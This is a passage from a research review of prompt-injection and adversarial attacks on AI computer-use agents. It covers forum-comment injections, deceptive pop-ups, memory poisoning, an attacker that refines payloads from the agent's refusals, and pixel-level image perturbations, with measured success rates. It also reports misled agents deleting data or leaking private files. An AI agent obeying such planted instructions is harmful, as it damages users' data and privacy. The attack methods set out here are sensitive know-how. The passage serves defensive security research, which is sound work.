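Single-decision tests overstate harm when something later in the loop stops the attack. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their single-screenshot results don't show how an attack develops over a whole task. Huang and colleagues ran agents on nine resettable websites and recorded both whether the agent clicked a planted element and whether the attacker's goal was met at the end of the run. With pop-ups, agents clicked the planted element in 52.4 percent of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 17.1 percent. Many agents left the attacker's path before finishing.

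Those averages cover eight models of very different ages and abilities. Across all the attacks that used page content, GPT-4o clicked the planted element in 74.6 percent of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1.9 percent. A single-decision test of that first click would have detected most of the two recent models' resistance, but it would have missed much of what happened after GPT-4o clicked.

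Huang and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if the agent has not undone the harm by the end of the run. This criterion is reasonable for a changed account setting, which the agent can change back, but less convincing for a message containing private data, because deleting the message later does not undo the disclosure.

### When later steps strengthen the attack

Testing a single decision can also lead to the opposite error, underestimating an attack, when the attack depends on earlier steps. Liu and colleagues spread an attack over three pages of a website. They placed only a navigation hint on the first page, presented the attacker's goal as a prerequisite for the user's task on the second, and on the third asked the agent to carry out that goal and then resume its work. On the longest tasks in a copy of GitLab, a code-hosting site, the full attack succeeded in 67 percent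 of runs. The third text alone succeeded in 25 percent, so a test using only that page would have underestimated the attack's success rate by more than half.

The same attack also worked better on longer tasks, with its success rate rising from 55 percent with six navigation steps to 71 percent with ten. Using invented histories, Liu and colleagues found that the longer an agent had followed a path, the more likely it was to continue, even down a wrong branch. The tool-calling study, where deeper payloads did worse, concerns a different factor. Distance lowers the chance that an agent meets a payload, while a long history can make the agent easier to mislead once it has met one. Agents usually reached Liu and colleagues' first text because it was on the page that user tasks visit most often.

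Retries also help the attacker, because a user who restarts a failed task unknowingly gives the attack another chance. In a version of the test with files instead of web pages, the attack succeeded on 25 percent of tasks in a single run and on 55 percent in at least one of three runs. If each run had an independent 25 percent chance, three runs would give 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent, so the measured gain is about what chance alone would produce.

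The screens in one run are not independent, because an agent that ignored a text once may well ignore it again. A 5 percent chance of success per screen therefore doesn't necessarily compound to 40 percent over ten screens, as it would if they were independent. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, attacks whose text reappeared in every later web address mostly did worse than a single block of text on the page. This shows that repetition doesn't guarantee success, but not that it is useless, because the two kinds of attack also differ in form.

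Some agents also keep a memory between tasks, which extends the loop beyond a single run. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack in which a user gives the agent a document and asks a question about it. The agent may answer correctly but also save a rule hidden in the document. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the saved rule makes the agent invite the attacker's account. A test of the first task alone could show a correct answer and no harm.

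*Hidden in Memory* (2026) expresses the success rate of a memory attack as the product of three rates: how often the agent stores the attacker's entry, how often it later retrieves it, and how often it then acts on it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemVenom*, assume that the attacker can already write to the memory, so their success rates leave out the first factor. Stored influence can also fade. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SynChain*, tested command-line agents built on a compromised model and measured average success above 93 percent when the harm was due in the first task of a chain and above 72 percent when it was due in the second. Success declined further in longer chains, which they attribute to the agents summarising and truncating what they had stored.

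## What does "black-box" mean when the target is a computer-use agent?

Studies disagree about what a black-box attacker lacks besides the model's weights and gradients. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) limits the attacker to the model's inputs and outputs, and adds a "grey-box" attacker who also has partial information, such as design details or logs. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) describes black-box attacks on computer-use agents by the attacker's ability to change the agent's surroundings, rather than by what the attacker knows. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) counts attackers as black-box even if they know every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials.

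"Black-box" is ambiguous partly because a computer-use agent has so many inputs and outputs. The inputs include the user's instruction and every screen, and the outputs include clicks, typed text, stated reasoning and changes to the computer. An attacker with query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, may therefore control and see many of these or only a few. The attacker in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) is near the low end of this range. This attacker runs a website and sees which of its pages the agent requests, in what order and when, but does not know the user's query and cannot see the agent's traffic to other sites.

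### Five questions the label leaves open

The table compares attackers from studies already discussed with those from four new ones. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker learn from failed attempts. *Magnetic Ads* (Navot) compares a visibly deceptive advertisement with one that looks normal to people. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) subtly alters a product photo in a web shop so that the agent picks that product. The attacker in *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) knows nothing about the user or agent and plants payloads widely.

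| Study | Model internals | User's task | Screen layout | Feedback from the target | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentHijack* | Weights and gradients | Several possible prompts | Page template and exact image position | Gradients in preparation, none afterwards | Up to 9,000 training steps, then one run per case |
| Navot, invisible ad | Weights and gradients | A guess at the button the agent needs | Device resolution | Gradients | 50 to 1,500 optimisation steps |
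| Seip and Hein | Weights of the original model, not of fine-tuned versions | Kind of task | Page grid, but not the photo's place in it | Gradients from the original model | Optimisation in advance, then one photo |
| Yang and colleagues, planted icons | None | Exact instruction | Full screenshot and the correct element's position | Click position | Up to 15 per screenshot |
| Xiong and colleagues | None | Exact instruction | Where the payload will appear | Screens, actions, returned reasoning and the evaluator's verdict | Up to 10 per task |
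| Navot, visible ad | None | A guess at the button the agent needs | Not stated | The model's answer | Fewer than 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Kind of task | Pages the attacker can read | None | One, without revision |
| Cao and colleagues | None | None | Not stated | None | Many placements, without revision |

Xiong et al., Liu et al. and Cao et al. all call their attackers black-box. Yet one of these attackers can study ten runs of the agent on the same task, while another cannot query the agent at all. We can't infer much about the second setting from a success rate measured in the first.

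Threat-model sections can also omit information that the attack uses. The one by Xiong and colleagues never mentions knowledge of the user's task, but the program that writes their payloads receives the task as an input. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, explicitly separates what its builders can access from what they give the model that writes the attacks. That model gets the user's request, the surrounding content, an accepted correct outcome and the criteria for success, which the paper acknowledges is more than the request alone.

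### SIR: an attacker who learns from refusals

Xiong and colleagues gave their attacker about as much feedback as possible without access to the model's internals. The attacker sees the screens, the agent's actions, any reasoning the model returns to the application, and a verdict on whether the attack worked. The attacker cannot see the weights, token probabilities, system prompt or hidden reasoning. They call this a "strict black box" on the project page, but concede in the paper that the feedback is richer than ordinary black-box access provides.

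They took 50 cases from RedTeamCUA, the benchmark of combined web and desktop tasks described earlier. In each case, the user asks for help with something like setting up a browser extension, and the agent reads a forum thread about it. The attacker controls one comment in that thread and cannot intervene once the agent starts. The harmful goals include deleting a file, stopping a service and sending private data elsewhere. The attack then proceeds in four stages:

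1. **Write.** A language model, Grok-4.3, receives the user's task and the attacker's goal. It drafts a comment using a few of eleven general principles of persuasion and placement that the researchers wrote in advance.
2. **Run.** The agent performs the task on a virtual machine, and a program checks the machine's files, services and permissions afterwards.
3. **Diagnose.** If the attempt fails, Grok-4.3 reads a summary of the run, including any reason the agent gave for refusing, and proposes a new principle.
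4. **Reuse.** The new principle joins a small library shared by all 50 cases, and later comments can draw on it.

The process stops at the first success or after ten attempts. An attempt succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal and finishes the user's task in the same run. The table gives the share of the 50 cases with at least one success. The fixed text is the benchmark's handwritten injection, which the researchers used once per case.

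| Model | Fixed text | Principles, no feedback | Principles with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

A developer who tested only the fixed text would have concluded that Gemini 3.5 Flash was nearly immune. But the comparison is uneven, because SIR had ten attempts per case. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating the fixed text would only reproduce the same injection, but an agent that refuses the text once may follow it on another run.

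The last two columns are a better test of feedback, since both allow ten attempts. Feedback added 14 to 20 percentage points on each model. The rates are imprecise because there are only 50 cases. For example, the 24 percent rate on Claude Opus 4.8 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 37 percent. The cases also share a library, so an early failure can help with a later case, and the order of the cases may affect the result.

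SIR's advantage comes from more than feedback. The researchers adapted an earlier method, MUZZLE, which also learns from up to ten real runs but rewrites the comment separately for each task. The adapted version succeeded on 14, 8 and 6 percent of cases, in the order of the table. SIR applies what it learns on one task to the next, which seems to make it more successful with the same number of runs.

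The agents still completed 94 to 98 percent of the users' tasks while under attack, so the users would have had little reason to suspect anything. Stealing data was harder than most other goals. It succeeded in two of ten cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and one of ten on each of the other models.

Someone who posts a forum comment can't normally watch a stranger's screen, but they can get feedback by rehearsing the attack on their own machine. If they can run the same agent, they can set up a copy of the forum, watch the agent fail and check the result. For the Claude models, Xiong and colleagues put the cost of rehearsal at roughly 150 to 250 dollars per round.

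They tested something close to this on 50 further cases, built around a user task that SIR had not practised on. They froze the library, allowed one attempt per case and gave the attacker no further feedback. Adding the library to the original principles raised success from 28 to 48 percent on Claude Opus 4.6, from 12 to 20 percent on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 6 to 26 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash. This attacker still knows the user's exact task, and learning that is harder than getting a subscription to the agent.

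### What access to the weights adds

Navot's study, a course project at the University of Washington, compares two ways of making an agent click an ad. In both, the attacker controls an ad on an otherwise trusted page and can guess which button the agent will look for.

The visible ad imitates the element the agent needs to click, much like ads that trick people with a fake download button. Navot tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, asking each model where to click to get a deal. For each model, Navot needed fewer than five queries to find an ad that fooled it three times out of three. This is only a proof of concept, but it required no access to the weights, and two of the three models are proprietary.

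The invisible ad starts from a genuine advertisement, which the attacker labels as the button the agent needs. The attacker then calculates how each pixel affects the model's error against that false label and changes the pixels slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this many times makes the model locate the button inside the ad. The calculation uses gradients, so it requires white-box access. A coarse version took less than a minute on a laptop, and a subtler one took about 20 minutes.

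Navot tested the invisible ad on a much weaker target, a small object detector (YOLOv8 Nano) that Navot had trained on about 60 screenshots from three shopping sites. The detector finds buttons but does not follow instructions or plan a task. The attack worked on different pages and at different positions, but failed when the screen resolution changed. Navot expects the method to work on large models too, but did not test this. The two ads were tested on different targets, so the results don't show which is more effective. They do show that the attacker needs the weights to hide the deception from people and ad reviewers.

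Seip and Hein provide a better comparison, since they tested several attacks on the same agents. In one setting with the open model Qwen3-VL, the agent chose the target product in about 20 percent of tests when the photo was unaltered. Their own attack, which uses the model's weights and makes only faint changes to the photo, raised this to 93 percent. Adding visible text to the photo, which doesn't require the weights, raised it to 43 percent. An earlier black-box attack with equally faint changes reached 17 percent, no better than the unaltered photo.

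Access to the weights matters less for text payloads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two automated attacks on agents that call tools through text instead of reading screenshots. One uses gradients to choose strings of characters to place around the attacker's command. The other needs only query access. A language model writes injections in ordinary language and refines the promising ones based on the target's responses.

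The gradient attack succeeded in 24 percent of test runs against the small open model Qwen3-4B, and the black-box search succeeded in 45 percent. Replacing characters at random worked about as well as following the gradients, so the gradients seem to have contributed little. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable optimisation within a reasonable computing budget, and a better gradient method might close it.

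### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who cannot use the target's weights can develop the attack on another model, called a surrogate, and then try the attack on the target. Success on the target is called transfer. The attacker can make thousands of attempts on the surrogate without querying the target, but those attempts help only if the two models share the weakness being attacked.

The gradient attack's strings transferred mainly to closely related models. Hofer and colleagues took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. On the larger Qwen3-32B, strings optimised for one task succeeded in 25 percent of runs, and those optimised for many tasks succeeded in 36 percent. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds succeeded in less than 2 percent of runs.

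Similarity between related models can still be a serious weakness, because companies build computer-use agents by fine-tuning open models. Seip and Hein assume an attacker has white-box access to the original model but only black-box access to its fine-tuned versions, and report that their altered photos work on both. A company that keeps its own weights secret may therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed on the public model it started from.

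Attacks that rely on meaning appear to transfer better between models than strings of odd characters do. For example, the icons planted by Yang and colleagues also misled models whose responses had not guided the search. Xiong and colleagues separately gave two principles learned from Claude Opus 4.6 to an attacker facing another model. Depending on the principle, success rose from 10 percent to 16 or 14 percent on Claude Opus 4.8, and from 8 percent to 18 or 12 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These gains are only two to five extra cases out of 50, so they are weak evidence on their own. But it makes sense that a plausible excuse or a confusing icon would mislead several models, while a string of odd characters works on only one.

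An attack can also transfer between tasks, so the attacker has less need to know what the user asked for. Hofer and colleagues compared black-box injections written for one known task with injections developed on a set of 18 practice cases. Both kinds succeeded about 45 percent of the time against Qwen3-4B. But when a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the injections, the success rate was 37 percent for those written for a known task and only 11 percent for those developed on the practice cases.

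The general injections succeeded in only 4.7 percent of runs against GPT-5, a stronger target, and in none from a travel-booking domain that had not been used to develop them. But in 30 percent of the test cases, at least one of four separately developed injections worked, so an attacker with several tries was far more dangerous than one limited to a single try.

### Should a test assume a well-informed attacker?

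Researchers who propose defences often assume that the attacker knows nearly everything. In *SecInfer* (2025), the attacker knows the user's instruction, the model's parameters and the whole defence. Hofer and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Details of a popular agent are likely to leak or be worked out by its users, so a defence that depends on keeping those details secret may not last.

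*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* argues that a defence which stops a well-informed attacker will also stop a less informed one. This follows if both have the same access to the screen, because the well-informed attacker can use every attack available to the less informed one.

An experiment measures particular attacks, not the best possible one. On Qwen3-4B, a developer who tested only the gradient attack, reasoning that white-box attackers are the strongest, would have recorded 24 percent and missed a black-box attack that reached 45 percent. An attacker with the weights could have used either method, so a test has to include the simpler attacks as well to support a claim about well-informed attackers.

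Others object that few real attackers have the powers such tests assume. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) accepts that letting an attacker change the environment at will helps to validate defences, but argues that this overstates real attackers' capabilities and cannot reflect real-world performance. Even *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which gives its attacker the model's weights and the full text the model receives, calls knowledge of that text "often unrealistic", but assumes it anyway to represent the strongest attack a user might face.

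This objection is right about what the rates mean, but it doesn't make worst-case tests less useful for judging a defence. The chance that a given user will come to harm depends on the success rate against a known task, but also on how many attackers can meet the study's assumptions, how often they try and how often they guess the task correctly.

Suppose a false invoice succeeds 20 percent of the time when the attacker has guessed the bookkeeper's request, and never otherwise. If the guess is right for one firm in 50, the success rate across all firms is 0.4 percent, so 20 percent greatly overstates the risk to a firm chosen at random. But an attacker who emails 10,000 such firms could expect 40 payments, or 19,200 euros at 480 euros each.

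## What can an outsider write on the screen?

An outsider can only do what the sites an agent visits allow anyone to do, such as post a review or buy an advertisement, or publish a web page of their own. They have no access to the victim's computer, the agent's program or the inner workings of those sites. Outsiders need less access than any other type of attacker, so they are probably the most numerous.

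| Position | What the outsider can write | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer or forum member | Text in a fixed place, sometimes an image | The site controls the layout and may delete the post |
| Sender of an email or message | Subject, body and attachments | The agent has to open it |
| Seller on a marketplace | Title, description and photos of a listing | The agent has to come across the listing |
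| Advertiser | The contents of an ad slot | The ad company may reject it, and the site sets its size |
| Owner of a website | Everything on the page, including forms, dialogs and link destinations | The agent has to visit the site |

Outsiders usually have to choose between controlling more of the page and reaching more visitors. The owner of an obscure website controls every pixel of it but has to attract the agent there. Someone who comments on a busy forum can reach many visitors, but only with a few lines of text.

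The payload can take several forms. It can be an open instruction to the agent, such as to upload a file. It can be misleading information that looks ordinary and contains no order, like the false account number in the invoice example. It can be an imitation pop-up that copies the look of a dialog from the website or operating system. It can also be hidden in small print that people skip but models read, such as a privacy policy. Many payloads combine these forms.

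### Open instructions in ads, chats and emails

*VPI-Bench*, by Cao and colleagues, tests open instructions on imitations of five platforms: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a chat service and an email service. The threat model has four parts, which together make up each of the 306 test cases:

- **The user's request** is harmless, for example to buy the cheapest glasses.
- **The web platform** is a working imitation of a site the user trusts.
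- **The visual payload** asks for something the user never wanted. It arrives as a pop-up advertisement on the shopping, travel and news sites, and as an ordinary message on the other two.
- **The environment** is an isolated computer or test account containing whatever the payload refers to. If the payload asks for bank details, there is a file of invented ones to steal.

Including the environment makes it possible to follow an attack from the first screen to the stolen file. Three language models read the record of each run and decide by majority whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it succeeded. Their verdicts matched human judgements 98 percent of the time for attempts and 95 percent for successes.

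The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded, averaged over three runs. The first two agents could control the whole computer, and the other two could control only a browser.

| Agent | Shopping | Travel | News | Chat | Email |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
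| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears twice, with very different results on the first three sites. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to extra safeguards in Anthropic's own computer-use software, which the browser agent lacked. But the two agents ran different test cases, so the safeguards may not explain the whole gap.

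Attacks seem to work better when they fit what the user asked for. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7 percent of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7 percent when asked for a summary. An extra message is less out of place when the agent is already writing and sending messages. An attacker who knows nothing about a particular user can still exploit this by placing the attack where users' tasks are likely to fit it.

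### Reaching the page and obeying it

*RedTeamCUA*, by Liao and colleagues, is stricter and lets the attacker add only text, and only where the site normally accepts it, namely in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. Pop-ups and changes to the page's layout are therefore out of scope.

The attacks start on the web and do their damage on the user's computer. In a forum thread about installing software, for example, the attacker's comment gives genuine installation steps but claims that the reader must first do something else, such as delete a system file. In other cases, the attacker wants the agent to copy a private file from the computer and post it online. The benchmark has 864 examples, which combine 9 user goals, 24 attacker goals, two ways of wording the request and two ways of writing the payload. The attacker doesn't know the user's request and has to guess it from the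 topic of the page, but the benchmark includes only cases where the guess is right.

Liao and colleagues use two settings to separate whether an agent reaches the payload from whether it obeys it. In the first, described earlier, scripted actions take the agent straight to the payload. An attack counts as successful on an example if any of three runs succeeds. GPT-4o was the most vulnerable agent in this setting. Attacks succeeded on 42.9 percent of examples against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools, and on 7.6 percent against Operator, an early OpenAI browser agent. Operator's rate was 30.9 percent if the user approved every request for confirmation.

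In the second setting, the agent starts at the beginning of the task and has to find the page itself. Liao and colleagues tested this setting on the 50 examples with the highest success rates and inspected the outcomes by hand. The table gives the number of examples for three agents, but four examples are missing for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Outcome | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
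|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never reached the page | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored the payload | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Recognised the attack | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Tried to obey but failed | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack succeeded | 25 of 50 | 38 of 46 | 25 of 50 |

The attack succeeded 50 percent of the time against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but it failed for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the page in 35 of 50 examples, tried to obey in 32 of those, and finished in 25. Most of the failures happened because the model got lost or couldn't finish. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better at operating the computer, which raised the attack's success rate to 83 percent. Opus 4.6 reached the page every time, and the attack failed only when the model recognised it.

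The 50 percent figure for Opus 4.6 applies to unusually dangerous examples. Xiong and colleagues measured 16 percent for the same model when they ran the benchmark's handwritten text once on each of 50 cases. The choice of cases and the number of runs probably explain part of the gap.

### Misleading text in ordinary places

Outsiders can write to even less of the screen on a phone, because Android controls which apps can draw on it. *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits its attacker to the parts of real apps that display other people's content, such as product descriptions, posts, messages and file names. The attacker cannot change the app, the operating system or the agent, and cannot read the agent's hidden reasoning.

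The test system AgentHazard simulates content written by an outsider without publishing anything. A program on the phone waits for a chosen screen to appear, then replaces the text of an existing element with the attacker's text. It makes the same change in the accessibility tree, so an agent that reads both the screen and the tree finds the same text in each. The attacker's text averages only about 10 tokens, or word fragments. In one example, the program replaces a file name with an instruction to click there to enable viewing notes.

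The benchmark's live part has 122 tasks across 12 apps. In each, the agent works through a whole task and encounters one payload. The static part has over 3,000 scenarios from 33 commercial apps, each requiring a single decision. An agent counts as misled if it clicks the attacker's element or gives up the task when the attacker wanted it to. The average misleading rate was 42.0 percent in the live tasks and 36.1 percent in the static scenarios.

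These averages mostly describe older models, because 10 of the 13 agent configurations in the live tests used GPT-4o or its smaller version. The static scenarios included newer models, and the rate was 53.9 percent for GPT-4o, 17.5 percent for GPT-5 and 13.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. In the live tasks, the lowest rate was 8.8 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces. UI-TARS-1.5 also completed more of the tasks than any other agent when there was no attack, so being bad at using a desktop doesn't explain its low rate. It did explain why a version of UI-TARS seemed safe in the *AgentHijack* tests described earlier.

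The false claims that worked best differed between models. GPT-4o was misled into stopping in 67.8 percent of cases and into a wrong click in 37.3 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 was misled into stopping in only 6.0 percent and into a wrong click in 22.8 percent. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses can include both kinds of text. On 18 of the live tasks, a single false statement misled the agent in 50 percent of runs, and repeating it three or five times did not raise the rate. Mixing the two kinds raised it to 83 percent, although the mixture also gave the agent two ways to fail.

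Text planted on the screen can cause much more harm than a wrong click. In one run, the user asked an agent to delete certain recipes, and the screen included a planted claim that the task was infeasible. The claim didn't mention deleting data, but the agent decided the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and cleared the app's data, which deleted every recipe. Liu, Ye and colleagues present this as an extreme case.

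### Pop-ups that imitate the interface

Zhang, Yu and Yang tested pop-up attacks in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2025, first released in 2024). They drew a box on the agent's screenshot containing a short phrase based on the user's request, an instruction to click at certain coordinates, and an "OK" label. They tested five models on 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks, adding a pop-up whenever the screen had enough space.

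On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86 percent of the steps where one was present. The test ignored the click, so the pop-up could reappear at the next step and the same agent could click it again. The share of tasks with at least one click can differ greatly from the share of steps. When the researchers added a warning to every step, GPT-4 Turbo clicked in only 5.9 percent of steps but at least once in 32 percent of tasks.

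The 86 percent figure also depends on the attacker knowing the user's request. When a language model had to guess the request from the rest of the screen, the click rate fell from 93 to 54 percent for a desktop agent that used only screenshots. For a web agent that also read a text description of the pop-up, it fell from 62 to 8 percent. A fake virus warning, which requires no guess, drew clicks in 90 percent of the desktop agent's steps but only 1 percent of the web agent's. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that the web agent's model had learned to avoid such warnings in text.

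Newer models vary widely in how often they interact with planted messages. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested five agents on 45 tasks in a copy of an online shop. Each agent received screenshots, the accessibility tree and a brief warning that websites may not be trustworthy. The ordinary pop-up offered a 90 percent discount, while a language model wrote the tailored messages to fit the user's goal. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent interacted with the planted message after it appeared.

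| Model | Ordinary pop-up | Tailored pop-up | Ordinary banner | Tailored banner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 83% | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 84% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 almost completely resisted these pop-ups, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is only weeks older, did no better than GPT-4o. In the browser study by Huang and colleagues, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely clicked planted elements. These rates can't be compared directly with the 86 percent, which counts steps.

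Banner attacks succeeded much less often than pop-up attacks, possibly because banners don't block the page. But an outside advertiser can usually buy a banner more easily than a dialog that covers someone else's site.

A pop-up is harder to recognise as an attack if it asks for something websites often ask for. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses six such notices, including a check that the visitor is human, an expired session and an offer of notifications. The text contains no malicious request, and the screenshot does not show where the button leads. Clicking it opens a file download, a fake sign-in page or a fake permission page.

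The study measured how far each attack got. Diversion means the agent reached the attacker's page, engagement means it tried to interact with that page, and compromise means it completed the final step, such as typing into the sign-in form. With no added defence, Qwen3-VL-8B was compromised in 89.3 percent of runs as a browser agent and in 92.0 percent as an agent that used only screenshots. Several defences that stopped nearly all of VPI-Bench's openly worded pop-ups did little against these attacks. All the models tested were fairly small, with at most 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial agents.

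### Is the controlled region realistic?

Outsiders don't normally have permission to open a dialog on a site like Amazon or the BBC. Zhang, Yu and Yang suggest that an attacker could buy an ad slot, email a clickable image, or exploit a security flaw in the website to insert code. The last option goes beyond what an ordinary advertiser can do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* puts its fake pop-ups inside ad banners for realism.

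Some attacks are realistic only for the site's owner. Shi and colleagues also raised the checkout total to 120 percent of the correct price, which a seller who writes product descriptions cannot do. With only the brief warning, all five agents went ahead in every run that reached checkout, including those using GPT-5.1, which is a serious weakness.

A pop-up attack can also assume more knowledge than an outsider has. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) improves on fixed pop-ups, many of which the agent could not dismiss, by generating ones with options to accept or refuse. A model writes their text from the agent's last three screenshots, so it fits the current task. The pop-ups look realistic, but an advertiser would not have those screenshots.

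The size of an injected element seems to matter less than the text in it. When Zhang, Yu and Yang halved the size of their pop-ups, the desktop agent's click rate fell only from 93 to 87 percent, but when they left the text out, it fell to 2 percent. AgentHazard's payloads show that a few words in a list can be enough. A small region may still not have room for the long explanation that some attacks need, such as those in RedTeamCUA.

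The agent also has to look at the region while harm is still possible. Cao and colleagues compared malicious messages in the agent's first screenshot with ones that appeared later, for example because the email was last in the inbox. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to the later messages and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the earlier ones, so neither position was consistently safe. An agent that reads the whole inbox will see the attacker's email wherever it is, but one that searches for "Alder Print" will see it only if the attacker has used that name.

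### Would a person notice?

Zhang, Yu and Yang designed pop-ups that they expected people to recognise and ignore. They argue that the attack is still realistic because people use agents so that they don't have to watch the screen. Visibility matters more when someone supervises the agent or when a site checks content before publishing it. The AgentHazard project page gives a detection rate of 37.9 percent for its planted text and 98.3 percent for pop-ups.

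*The Obvious Invisible Threat* compared agents with people. The researchers took 39 tasks on 19 websites, such as booking a flight or finding a doctor, and made six malicious versions of each, 234 pages in total. Six agents attempted all 234, and 39 people recruited online did six tasks each.

In the small-print attack, a privacy policy appears before the task is finished. It contains a harmful instruction, such as to open a phishing page and enter private data, and gives a plausible reason to follow it. Of the other two attacks in the table, one adds a form field that asks for irrelevant private information, and the other adds a link to a phishing page.

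| Participant | Small print | Irrelevant field | Phishing link |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator | 17.9% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.0% | 25.6% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 17.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 23.1% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.4% | 76.9% | 38.5% |
| People | 89.7% | 74.4% | 38.5% |

People seem to have done worst on the small print, but failure was defined differently for people and agents. An agent failed only if it carried out the instruction hidden in the policy, while a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering private data that the task did not require. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy. The researchers attribute people's failures to not reading such text, and agents' failures to giving it as much weight as everything else on the page. The rates are consistent with this, but the policy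 also gave a reason for its request, which may have influenced the agents more than the small print did.

Operator completed only 26 to 51 percent of the tasks, depending on the attack, so its low rates may partly reflect a failure to finish rather than caution.

In another version, the form had a paid subscription already switched on. Five of the six agents left it on in 87 to 100 percent of cases, and Operator did so in 74 percent. It is unclear how the agents compare with people, because the paper gives the rate for people as 77 percent in one place and 36 percent in another.

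The attacker in this study controls the whole page, so the results apply to the owner of a malicious site or someone who has broken into a legitimate one. Someone who can only post reviews cannot rewrite an airline's privacy policy or add a field to its booking form.

The researchers conclude that human oversight may not reliably prevent these failures. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the participants did the tasks themselves, with invented personal data, rather than supervising an agent. A supervisor might overlook a sentence in a privacy policy but still notice when the agent opens an unfamiliar page and types in a health insurance number. The false invoice would give no such warning, because the bookkeeper would see the agent open an invoice, go to the bank and fill in the form as requested. To discover the fraud, the bookkeeper would have to check the account number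 against an earlier invoice.

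## What can an attacker do with an image alone?

An image can steer an agent without any readable instruction, unlike the comments, notices and pop-ups described so far. The attacker adjusts the image's pixels to make a particular output likely, but to a person it looks like an ordinary product photo or wallpaper, perhaps slightly grainy.

### How small pixel changes steer a model

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The attacker chooses a target output, such as a command to open a certain web address. As with Navot's invisible ad, a program then adjusts the pixels repeatedly, often thousands of times, to make that output more likely.

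A fixed limit keeps the changes hard to see. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and a limit of 8/255 means that no value may end up more than 8 steps from the original. Suppose a pixel starts at (200, 120, 4). Its red value may then lie between 192 and 208, its green value between 112 and 128, and its blue value between 0 and 12, since values can't be negative. If the optimisation pushes red to 211, the program cuts it back to 208. In symbols, if x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the limit ε is a bound on the largest single change:

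‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once. An image of 900 by 900 pixels has 2.43 million values. If each step on each value raised the target's score by a millionth of a point, eight steps on every value would raise it by about 19 points, while the same change to a single pixel would have almost no effect. Real models don't respond this evenly, but many tiny changes can still add up.

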